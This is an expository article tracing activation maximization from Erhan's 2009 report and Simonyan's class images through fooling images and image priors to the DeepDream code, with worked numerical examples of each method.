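# DeepDream and activation maximization: what Alexander Mordvintsev added to earlier methods

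## Activation maximization before DeepDream: Erhan in 2009 and Simonyan in 2013

Activation maximization is a way to find out what a given part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, starts from some image, and changes the image step by step until that part responds strongly. DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev and two colleagues at Google published in 2015, is based on this principle and became famous for turning ordinary photographs into dream-like pictures. The principle got its name in 2009, but researchers had been optimizing the inputs of neural networks since the 1980s.

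### Networks, units and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each category, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks, which are built as a stack of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes how they work. Each layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of numbers, over the output of the layer below, multiplying and adding at every position. Negative results are then set to zero (rectification), and some layers pass on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). A unit is a single artificial neuron that computes this sum at one position, and its activation is the number it outputs. A channel is one filter applied at every position. The final layer produces a raw class score, or logit, for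 each category, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The numbers in the filters are the network's weights, and training sets them using gradients. The gradient of a quantity gives, for each number the quantity depends on, how fast the quantity would rise if that number increased slightly. During training, the quantity is the network's error on labelled images, and the adjustable numbers are the weights. An algorithm called back-propagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, and training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

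Activation maximization uses the same machinery with the roles swapped. The weights stay frozen and the pixels move, uphill this time, on whatever activation $a$ the researcher has chosen. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Training ends with a network, whereas this ends with a picture.

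Researchers can search a collection of photographs for those that most excite a unit, instead of generating a new image. Neuroscientists did roughly that in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. Nguyen and colleagues list the drawbacks of using this method on artificial networks. If a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. The collection also may not contain the most informative image.

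### Maximizing one unit at a fixed norm

The method's name comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Researchers could already display the weights of a first layer as little pictures, since those weights line up with pixels. For higher layers they had much less. The report's proposal was to treat the question as an optimization problem:

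$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} \; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights, and $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The norm must equal a fixed number $\rho$. Without a limit on the norm, the problem has no solution even for a first-layer unit, because Erhan and colleagues use "activation" to mean the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant, before any squashing function, and increasing the image's contrast can always make that sum larger. With the limit, the best input for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its own filter, so for that layer the method reproduces the filters people were already displaying.

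For units in higher layers, no formula gives the image that maximizes activation, so Erhan and his colleagues searched for it by gradient ascent. They started from an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1. At each step, they moved the image along the gradient and rescaled it so that its norm matched the average norm of the dataset's images. They repeated this until the activation had more or less stopped rising. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. They also tried forcing the pixels to stay between 0 and 1, as in real digit images, but this produced worse pictures.

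The networks were small and of types now rarely used. One was a deep belief net, a stack of three layers, each of which learns a probabilistic model of the output of the layer below. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn to reconstruct their input from a deliberately corrupted copy. Neither network used labels for the results shown. The data were 2.5 million distorted MNIST handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

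For the digits, some third-layer units produced shapes resembling digits. For the natural patches, the second and third layers produced gratings and corners. Erhan and colleagues were surprised that most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum values. The activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels, so gradient ascent could easily have ended at different peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these functions tend to have one dominant peak.

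Erhan and his colleagues also checked whether the optimized images excited all units indiscriminately. They fed each unit's image to the network and recorded the other units' responses as well. The strong responses were mostly in the unit for which the image had been made. This is decent evidence that the patterns are specific, but it doesn't show how well they describe the unit's behaviour on real images. They could judge this only by eye, and they admitted that they lacked an objective measure for comparing their method with the alternatives. One alternative was to fix a unit of the deep belief net "on" and sample inputs from the net. This produced images much closer to actual digits, whereas activation maximization produced something more like isolated features.

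On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the restarts no longer converged to a single optimum. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and tiny patches had been easy because their distributions are simple, and guessed that convolutional networks might make the method work on larger images.

Zeiler and Fergus later objected that the method needs careful initialization and shows nothing about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that don't affect the unit's response. The first objection fits the 20 by 20 result but is hard to reconcile with the 12 by 12 one. The second is harder to answer, because one best image cannot show a range. Agreement between restarts may make this problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, and note that runs started from different random images often produce similar results. A researcher who sees the same picture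 nine times may conclude that the unit has one preferred pattern when it has several.

### Class images and saliency maps

Researchers soon applied the technique to larger networks. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a large network without labels and found a unit that appeared to detect faces. Because the network had no labeled outputs, they needed a separate set of annotated images to identify this unit. They then searched for the input of norm 1 that maximized the unit's output, and the result looked like a face.

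A network trained with labels removes that step, since each output belongs to a known class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took this route and believed they were the first to apply the method to classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their network had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. It had trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and its top guess was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images. For a class $c$ with score $S_c$, they looked for the image

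$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

The second term is an L2 penalty, which subtracts the squared norm of the image multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Large pixel values therefore remain only if they raise the score by more than they add to the penalty. The 2009 method fixed the norm, but here it can vary, and a larger $\lambda$ favors a smaller norm. The optimization started from an all-zero image. The network had been trained on images with the average training image subtracted, so Simonyan and his colleagues added that average back at the end.

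The resulting images each combined several aspects of a class's appearance. An image prior pushes the result towards natural-looking images. The L2 penalty is among the weakest such priors, and it does little against the fine pixel noise that later work had to suppress.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score rather than the softmax probability because they wanted the optimizer to work only on the class in question, and a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, for example, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.88. If the second score then drops to −3 while the first stays the same, the probability rises to 0.99, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. They also tried maximizing the probability and found the results "not visually prominent".

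Nguyen and colleagues point out, however, that an image made to maximize the score for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the score for "impala", because the two antelopes look so alike. Someone who wants to see what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit therefore has reason to maximize the softmax probability instead. The 2013 experiment showed only which objective gave clearer pictures with an L2 penalty.

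The same paper introduced a second use of the gradient, the saliency map, which readers often confuse with the class image. It starts from an existing photograph $I_0$ and shows which of its pixels most affect the score for a class. Close to $I_0$, one can approximate the score by a linear function,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

so the size of each entry of $w$ measures how strongly the score reacts to a small change in that pixel. For a colour image, the map takes the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. The whole thing costs a single backward pass and the photograph never changes. A class image takes many such passes, each at a new image, and ends with a picture that belongs to no photograph. Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged that Baehrens and others had used a similar derivative in 2010 for Bayesian classifiers.

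Simonyan's group also showed that the gradient carries information about where an object is, by using the saliency maps to locate objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to classify the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, this method had a 46.4% error rate with five guesses per image. The winner had 29.9%, but the saliency method was trained without bounding boxes, and it beat the group's fully supervised entry from the year before, which had 50.0%.

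The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus projects one activation for a given image back to the pixels, using flipped filters and a record of which positions held the maximum in each max pooling step. Simonyan and colleagues compared this method with back-propagation layer by layer and found that the two differ only at rectification. Back-propagation blocks the signal wherever the forward input was negative, while the deconvolutional network blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. They considered their gradient approach more general because it can be applied to any unit, including the class scores.

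### A two-pixel example

The relation between the three calculations is easier to see in a network small enough to solve by hand. Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit computes $S = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. Its weight vector is (3, 4), which has norm 5.

Erhan and colleagues fix the norm of the image. If the norm is 10, the best image is (6, 8), which points in the same direction as the weights (3, 4) and is twice as long. The activation is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

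With Simonyan and colleagues' penalty and $\lambda = 0.5$, the quantity to maximize is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 0.5(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. Its slopes are $3 - x_1$ and $4 - x_2$, which are both zero at (3, 4). A smaller penalty, $\lambda = 0.25$, would give (6, 8) again, so for a linear unit the constraint and the penalty produce images that differ only in contrast. The saliency values are the slopes of $S$ itself, which are 3 and 4 at every image, so all three procedures give the same pattern.

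This agreement depends on the slopes being the same everywhere. In a deep network they are not, because rectification switches parts of the network on and off as the image changes. Add one rectified term to the example:

$$S = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 6\max(0,\, x_1 - 5)$$

The slopes are still 3 and 4 while the first pixel is below 5, but above 5 they become 9 and 4. The saliency values now depend on the photograph. They are 3 and 4 for the image (1, 1), and 9 and 4 for (8, 1). The penalized climb with $\lambda = 0.5$, starting from zero, still stops at (3, 4), below the threshold, and misses a better solution at (9, 4). Starting with a small positive $x_1$, the climb at norm 10 moves toward (6, 8), crosses the threshold on the way, and ends near (9.1, 4.1) with an activation of about 68.5. At norm 5 it would have ended at (3, 4). With thresholds like this one, of which a real network has an enormous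 number, the best pattern at one norm need not be a rescaled copy of the best pattern at another, and where a climb ends can depend on where it began.

### Earlier work on optimizing inputs

Erhan and colleagues described activation maximization as new "to the best of our knowledge". How well does this hold up?

In *Creation By Refinement*, Lewis (1988) had already trained a network to rate melodies and then used it to compose new ones. He wrote thirty five-note figures by hand for the training set, marking them as good if they moved mostly by small steps, thirds and fifths, and bad if they jumped about or were too repetitive. The network had hidden layers of 105 and 35 units and a single output for the rating. After training, Lewis set the target output to "good", started with a random melody, and used gradient descent to change the melody until the output error was small. If the search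 got stuck at a large error, he restarted it from another random melody. The new melodies moved by steps and triads as intended, but they did not show the preference for ending on the opening note.

Lewis saw that the procedure would work with any network that learns by gradient descent, because an input can be treated as another weight, attached to an imaginary constant signal. He also saw that the search may find inputs that the network scores highly only because nothing like them appeared in training, a problem image researchers would meet again. His remedy was to add the bad creations to the training set as counterexamples and train again. In *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm* (1991), he extended the method to doodles and to a texture of 64 by 64 pixels, and called the results so far "unimpressive".

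Lewis's method is mathematically close to the 2009 one. Lewis aimed for a target output, while Erhan and colleagues maximized an activation, and the two are equivalent if the target is the top of the output's range. Lewis's purpose was quite different, since he wanted melodies and had no interest in what any hidden unit was doing.

Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, had already fixed a network's weights and sent the error back to the input. His network turned letters into speech sounds for seven short words, such as "car" and "won", and he ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit Williams with introducing the technique and say that Linden and Kindermann rediscovered it independently. Linden (1992), in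 a Usenet post titled *Re: Network Inversion*, also named the 1986 paper as the first publication he had found on the technique. The same post mentions experiments he and Kindermann did with handwritten digits in 1988 and 1989, so the technique had been applied to images by then.

The claim therefore fails for gradient steps on the input and for random starts and restarts. It is stronger for the use of these techniques to visualize deep networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, acknowledge that researchers, including Williams, had applied "very similar methods" to early networks, but still credit Erhan and colleagues with introducing activation maximization for this purpose. That seems fair, since the 2009 report took a known method of working backwards through a network, applied it to individual hidden units several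 layers up, and used the resulting images as evidence about those units. Even this credit is not fully settled, because Le and colleagues cite both the 2009 report and a 2005 paper by Berkes and Wiskott for the idea of finding a unit's optimal stimulus numerically.

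## Image priors: fooling images and Yosinski's toolbox

An image that strongly activates a unit may not look like anything recognisable. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels is made up of about 155,000 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like television static. Classifiers are trained only on photographs, so their behaviour on other images is what Mahendran and Vedaldi call "unspecified". Gradient ascent raises the activation whether or not the image still resembles a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues' L2 penalty does not preserve that resemblance, because it ignores how the pixels are arranged.

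### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images using only a network's confidence as a guide. They had hoped the search would produce recognizable pictures. They mainly tested AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, but also used LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST digits.

Most of the experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but no gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher than the current best for any class, it replaces that image.

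The evolutionary algorithm encoded images in two ways. The direct encoding stores three colour values for each pixel and mutates them independently, starting from random noise. The indirect encoding stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One mutation to a CPPN can change the whole picture, and its sine and Gaussian functions tend to produce repetition and symmetry. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognizable pictures from CPPNs by selecting the ones they liked, so the algorithm could produce such pictures too.

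On ImageNet, the directly encoded images reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image scoring at least 99%. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly. Most of the CPPN images were unrecognizable. LeNet was easier to fool, and both encodings reached a median of 99.99% within 200 generations.

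Nguyen and his colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. This produced images with 99.99% confidence that were again mostly unrecognizable. Gradient ascent changes individual pixels, as the direct encoding does, so the 21.59% probably reflects the weakness of the evolutionary search more than AlexNet's resistance. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) provide good evidence for this in *SPOOF*. Their rerun of the direct encoding gave 25.89%, close to the original, but the median rose to 99.91% when they allowed about six times as many queries per class.

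The CPPN images shared some features with their target classes. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

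In an experiment reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), 200 people looked at 48 of these images, each shown with AlexNet's label and a random alternative, and could often guess which label the network had chosen. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. It reports that agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for such factors. Both results are compatible with the starfish example, since orange on blue is enough to choose "starfish" over "bagel" but not to name a starfish unprompted.

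### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that these classifiers are discriminative models. A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A generative model learns the joint probability

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

and therefore also $p(x)$, how likely the image is to occur at all. A discriminative model only needs to divide the space of images into regions, and a class's region can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs.

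A one-dimensional example shows how this produces confident mistakes. Suppose two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1. The correct probability of the right-hand class is then $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. This is 0.88 at the class's centre, $x = 1$, and above 0.999999 at $x = 7$, yet inputs from that class are about 66 million times rarer at 7 than at the centre. A search for maximum confidence will continue past $x = 7$. A model that also estimated $p(x)$ could discount such inputs, but Nguyen and colleagues noted that the generative models of the time didn't scale to ImageNet.

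Fooling images are different from adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues had described in 2013. An adversarial example begins as a real photograph that the network classifies correctly. A change too small for people to notice then makes the network misclassify it, for example by labeling a lion a "library". A fooling image starts from noise, a blank image or a random pattern instead of a photograph. An adversarial example has crossed a nearby boundary between the regions described above, whereas a fooling image can lie deep inside a region, far from any training image.

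Nguyen and colleagues tried training networks to recognize fooling images as a separate class. For ImageNet, they added 9,000 CPPN images as a 1,001st class and trained a new network. Images evolved against it had a median confidence of only 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The new network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images to the fooling class, so it had apparently learned to detect the CPPN style. The method failed for MNIST, even after they repeated the cycle to train 15 networks in all. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but images evolved against the last network still had a median confidence of 99.15%. The researchers suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

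A 2025 rerun makes the ImageNet result look less reassuring. When Gupta and colleagues retrained AlexNet with a fooling class, its median confidence on CPPN images fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. However, they retrained only the final layer, while the 2014 experiment trained a whole network, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Newer architectures still have the problem. Gupta and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With the original budget, directly encoded images reached a median confidence of 95.08% on it. They then tried a much simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one pixel at a time and keeps each change that raises the confidence. This search reached 99.61% on ViT-B/16 after changing under 4% of the image.

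The problem also extends beyond classifiers. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, applied a similar search to OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well images match captions. Changing an average of 0.29% of the colour values in a white image made the intended caption rank first among 1,000 for 94.1% of targets. The average match score was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi had pointed out that the 2014 classifier had no background class for meaningless images. That may have made fooling easier, but a forced choice between labels cannot explain why OpenCLIP gives these altered white images higher absolute scores, on average, than real photographs.

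### Stronger priors

If a discriminative network has learned only what separates the classes, activation maximization can reveal little. A network could recognize jaguars by their spots and ignore their four legs, and then no optimization would bring the legs out. In June 2015, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues proposed instead, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, that the earlier priors "may simply have been too weak". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who wrote the fooling paper, were among the five coauthors. They suggested looking for images that are probable under both the classifier's $p(y \mid x)$ and some model of $p(x)$, which an image prior crudely approximates.

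One such prior already targeted noise directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were reconstructing photographs from a network's activations, and penalized the total variation of the image,

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Take two rows of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The L2 penalty is 2 for both. With $\beta = 1$, total variation is 1 for the first row, which has a single edge, and 3 for the flickering one.

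Choosing the exponent $\beta$ means trading off spikes against blurred edges. With $\beta = 1$, a jump from 0 to 1 gets the same total penalty as ten steps of 0.1, and the reconstructions contained isolated spikes. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty for the jump is still 1 but the total for the ten steps is only 0.1, so the spikes disappear and edges blur. Mahendran and Vedaldi also applied the penalty to activation maximization in their later paper. Researchers still use it. *SALVE* (2025) combines it with an L2 penalty, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

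Yosinski and his colleagues used operations on the image where Mahendran and Vedaldi had used a penalty. Each step of their method is

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the usual gradient step, with step size $\eta$. The operation $r_\theta$ then replaces the result with a slightly more regular version. This is more flexible than subtracting a penalty, because $r_\theta$ need not be the gradient of any function. They combined four operations:

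- L2 decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours and so suppresses fine patterns. Blurring is slow, but several narrow blurs equal one wider blur, so the program can do it only every few steps.
- Clipping pixels of small norm sets the faintest pixels to zero. Without it, every pixel drifts towards some pattern that adds a little to the activation, even far from the main object.
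- Clipping pixels of small contribution sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation. Measuring this exactly would take one run of the network per pixel, over 51,000 in all. Yosinski and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each colour value by its gradient, adding up the three products for a pixel and taking the absolute value.

Clipping by norm and clipping by contribution can remove different pixels. In a grey image, a pixel of value 0.9 with gradient 0.01 contributes about 0.009, while one of value 0.1 with gradient 2 contributes about 0.2. Clipping by norm would remove the 0.1 pixel first, while clipping by contribution would start with the 0.9 pixel.

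Applied too strongly, some of the operations ruined the image or stopped the optimization from working. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and chose four that complemented one another:

| L2 decay per step | Blur | Faintest pixels set to zero | Least contributing pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | none |
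| 0.3 | none | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | width 1.0, every 4 steps | none | none |
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | none | 90% |

They considered the third combination the best and used it for most of their published images. It has no clipping, and its decay reduces pixel values by only 0.01% per step, so the blur provides most of the regularization. The supplement to the fooling paper had already combined L2 decay, blurring and small-norm clipping, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) credits that paper with introducing image blurring. The new operation was clipping by contribution, though the systematic search probably mattered more.

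Yosinski and colleagues reported that they could nearly always guess the class from a set of these images. But they were judging images they had selected for being interpretable, so this is weak evidence about how often the method works. Their beetle images are better evidence for the claim about weak priors. Some have a coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels, and a blur of width 1 contains no information about beetles, so that structure must have come from the classifier. The classifier had therefore learned more than isolated distinguishing marks.

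This doesn't refute the fooling results, because the same network can give high scores to both a beetle and a meaningless pattern, and the prior helps determine which one the search finds. In the fooling paper's supplement, stronger blurring made some images clearer, but many classes then never reached 99% confidence.

### Where the high-frequency noise comes from

Blurring and total variation suppress fine noise, but Olah and his colleagues note that they also suppress real edges. It would help to know why gradient ascent favours such noise.

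Yosinski and colleagues based a hypothesis on the network's first layer, which contains filters for edges at various frequencies. Over the ImageNet validation photographs, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had a mean activation of 90, and the five highest-frequency ones 5.4. For a second-layer unit to draw equally on both, its weights for the high-frequency filters must be about 17 times larger. Back-propagation multiplies the gradient by these weights on its way to the pixels, so fine patterns receive much larger gradients. They called this explanation tentative, and it assumes, among other things, that an average describes a filter's activations well.

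A second cause is the way networks shrink images. In many convolutional layers, the filter moves more than one pixel at a time, and the size of this step is called the stride. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that the backward pass then covers the pixels unevenly if the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with all weights equal to 1, moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice, so the gradient of the summed output is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), even though nothing in the image distinguishes those two pixels. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical overlaps multiply, so some pixels get up to four times the gradient of others, in a checkerboard pattern. DeepDream's jitter, a random shift of the image before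 each step, cancels some of this unevenness.

A filter can produce uneven gradients even when it covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a two-by-two filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1, moving two pixels at a time. It covers every pixel exactly once, but in each block of four pixels, one receives a gradient of −1 and the others +1.

Max pooling causes a less regular pattern. In the backward pass, it sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value in a neighbourhood, while average pooling spreads the gradient evenly. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the difference in ResNet50, a much deeper convolutional network. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max pooling step, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced it. An untrained ResNet50 showed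 a similar jump. Yosinski's hypothesis depends on learned weights, so it can't explain this part of the noise, though both causes could operate in a trained network.

Neither cause explains why fooling images exist. The evolutionary searches found them without using a gradient. A distorted gradient can explain why gradient ascent moves toward fine patterns, but the network must also score those patterns highly, and architecture alone doesn't explain why it does. In 2017, Olah and colleagues still wrote that they did not fully understand how the patterns form.

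### The Deep Visualization Toolbox

The 2015 paper also introduced the Deep Visualization Toolbox, software that is useful even without the new priors. Yosinski and Lipson had demonstrated a forerunner in *Playing with Convnets* at the 2014 NIPS conference, where visitors could stand in front of a camera and watch a network's activations change. The toolbox shows the activations of any layer live, for a webcam or a stored image. When the user selects a channel, the toolbox displays images optimized for that channel, the nine training image patches that activate it most, and a version of those patches made with Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional method.

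The main example is conv5_151, one of 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer, each of which the toolbox draws as a 13 by 13 grid of activations. ImageNet has no class for faces, but this channel activates wherever a face appears, even as the person moves or the lighting changes. Its nine top training patches all show human faces, but it also responded to a cat in live use and to a stored photograph of lions. Someone who saw only the patches might therefore mistake it for a detector of human faces alone.

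The webcam also exposed a weakness in the final layers. When no ImageNet object was in view, the class probabilities fluctuated considerably, often because of camera noise alone, while many detectors in the fifth layer stayed steady.

Optimized images can reveal features that a search through photographs misses. For example, another channel, conv5_2, responds most strongly to dog faces, and none of its top nine patches contains flowers. But it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket in front of the camera, and flower-like patterns were partly visible in its optimized images.

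## DeepDream: amplifying what a layer detects in a picture

The methods described so far mostly start from noise or a blank image, and the researcher chooses in advance which unit or class to maximize. In June 2015, the same month Yosinski and colleagues published their stronger priors, three Google employees wrote a blog post that also described a different method, which starts from a photograph and lets the network's response to it determine what to strengthen.

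### Two procedures in one post

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) began with class images like those Simonyan and colleagues had made in 2013. To produce an image of a banana, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from random noise and gradually changed it to strengthen the network's response for "banana". This worked poorly until they added a prior that required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell classes apart holds so much of the information needed to generate images.

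The dumbbells in their class images had muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and his colleagues suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualization could help correct such training failures. Since the prior has no information about arms, the images are good evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score. They are weaker evidence that the network had failed to learn what a dumbbell is, because a classifier can use arms as an extra clue and still recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. The post doesn't report testing the network on dumbbells without arms.

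In the other procedure, the user supplies a photograph and picks a layer instead of a target class, and the program strengthens whatever that layer already detects in the photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues described the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The code they later released uses this procedure, and the name DeepDream usually refers to it, though Mahendran and Vedaldi note that people sometimes call class images "deep dreams" as well.

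The post cites four related works for the class images and none for the layer procedure. This is only weak evidence that the procedure was new, since blog posts tend to have few citations. Nguyen and colleagues treat DeepDream as a form of the older method, activation maximization, applied to a group of neurons instead of one.

### One step of the code

The post contains no formulas and omits several details that matter for the result. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made these public on July 1, 2015, when they announced in *DeepDream* that they were releasing their code as a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. The notebook uses the software library Caffe to run GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2015) presented GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper With Convolutions*. They had designed it under the codename Inception, which is where the name "Inceptionism" comes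 from. One of the designers, Dumitru Erhan, was also the first author of the 2009 report that named activation maximization.

By default, the code works on a layer in the middle of GoogLeNet called inception_4c/output. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw two random whole numbers from −32 to 32 and shift the image by that many pixels horizontally and vertically. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
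2. Run the image forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Copy the layer's activations into the place where back-propagation expects a gradient, and propagate them back to the pixels.
4. Divide the resulting pixel gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the image.
5. Shift the image back and clip any colour values that have left the range from 0 to 255.

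The copying in item 3 may look like a trick, but it amounts to choosing an objective. Back-propagation normally starts from the derivative of the objective with respect to each activation $a_i$. If the objective is half the sum of the squared activations, that derivative is the activation itself:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_j a_j^2\right) = a_i$$

In the notebook, the stated goal is to maximize the layer's L2 norm. The gradient of this norm differs from that of the squared norm only in length, and item 4 rescales the gradient, so both objectives lead to the same steps. *Feature Visualization* later listed the squared version as the DeepDream objective.

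The rescaling also makes each step change the colour values by an average of 1.5 on the 0–255 scale, whatever the size of the raw gradient. A user can therefore switch to another layer without finding a new step size. Ten steps change the colour values by at most 15 on average, which helps keep the photograph recognizable.

The random shift, or jitter, counteracts the uneven gradients caused by a network's strides. Without it, two pixels in the earlier seven-pixel example get twice the push of the others at every step. With jitter, the double push lands on different pixels each time, and every pixel gets the same average push, 9/7, over all seven possible shifts.

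Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the Inceptionism work with introducing jitter as a regularizer, and they soon adopted it with much smaller shifts. When they maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, jitter produced larger and crisper structures. DeepDream relies on jitter more heavily because the released code has no penalty on the image and no blurring. Besides jitter and clipping, the starting photograph and the order in which the code works through different image sizes probably keep the pictures from turning into noise.

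### Octaves

The code runs these steps on the photograph at four sizes, which the notebook calls octaves, starting with the smallest. Each is 1.4 times as large as the one before. If one side of the photograph is 1,000 pixels long, that side is about 364, 510, 714 and then 1,000 pixels long at the four sizes. The code takes ten steps at each size, or 40 in all.

To carry the new patterns over to a larger size, the code enlarges only the changes, because enlarging the whole altered picture would blur the photograph. After ten steps, it subtracts the shrunken photograph from the altered one to get the "detail". It enlarges this detail by a factor of 1.4 and adds it to the next version of the photograph, which comes from the original. For example, if a pixel had the value 120 in the shrunken photograph and 138 after ten steps, the detail there is +18. If the corresponding pixel in the next version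 is 125, the new octave starts from 143. Only the detail loses sharpness, and the next ten steps can add finer structure to it.

Octaves matter because a unit responds to a window of fixed size in pixels. A window of 100 pixels covers 27% of the width of the smallest image but only 10% of the largest. A dog's head that forms within that window in the smallest image ends up about 274 pixels wide in the finished picture. Later octaves can then add smaller heads inside it, which gives DeepDream images their nested, fractal look.

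### How strong responses outgrow weak ones

Suppose a layer has three units whose activations for a photograph are 3, 1 and 0. The DeepDream objective pushes each unit in proportion to its activation. If each step could directly raise each activation by a tenth of its value, the activations would be 3.3, 1.1 and 0 after one step and about 7.8, 2.6 and 0 after ten. The gap between the first two units would have grown from 2 to about 5.2, while the third would have stayed at 0.

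If a researcher maximized only the second unit, the pushes would be 0, 1 and 0. The picture would fill with whatever excites that unit, although the first unit responded three times as strongly to the photograph. Squaring the activations favours the strongest responses, whereas maximizing their plain sum would push both active units equally.

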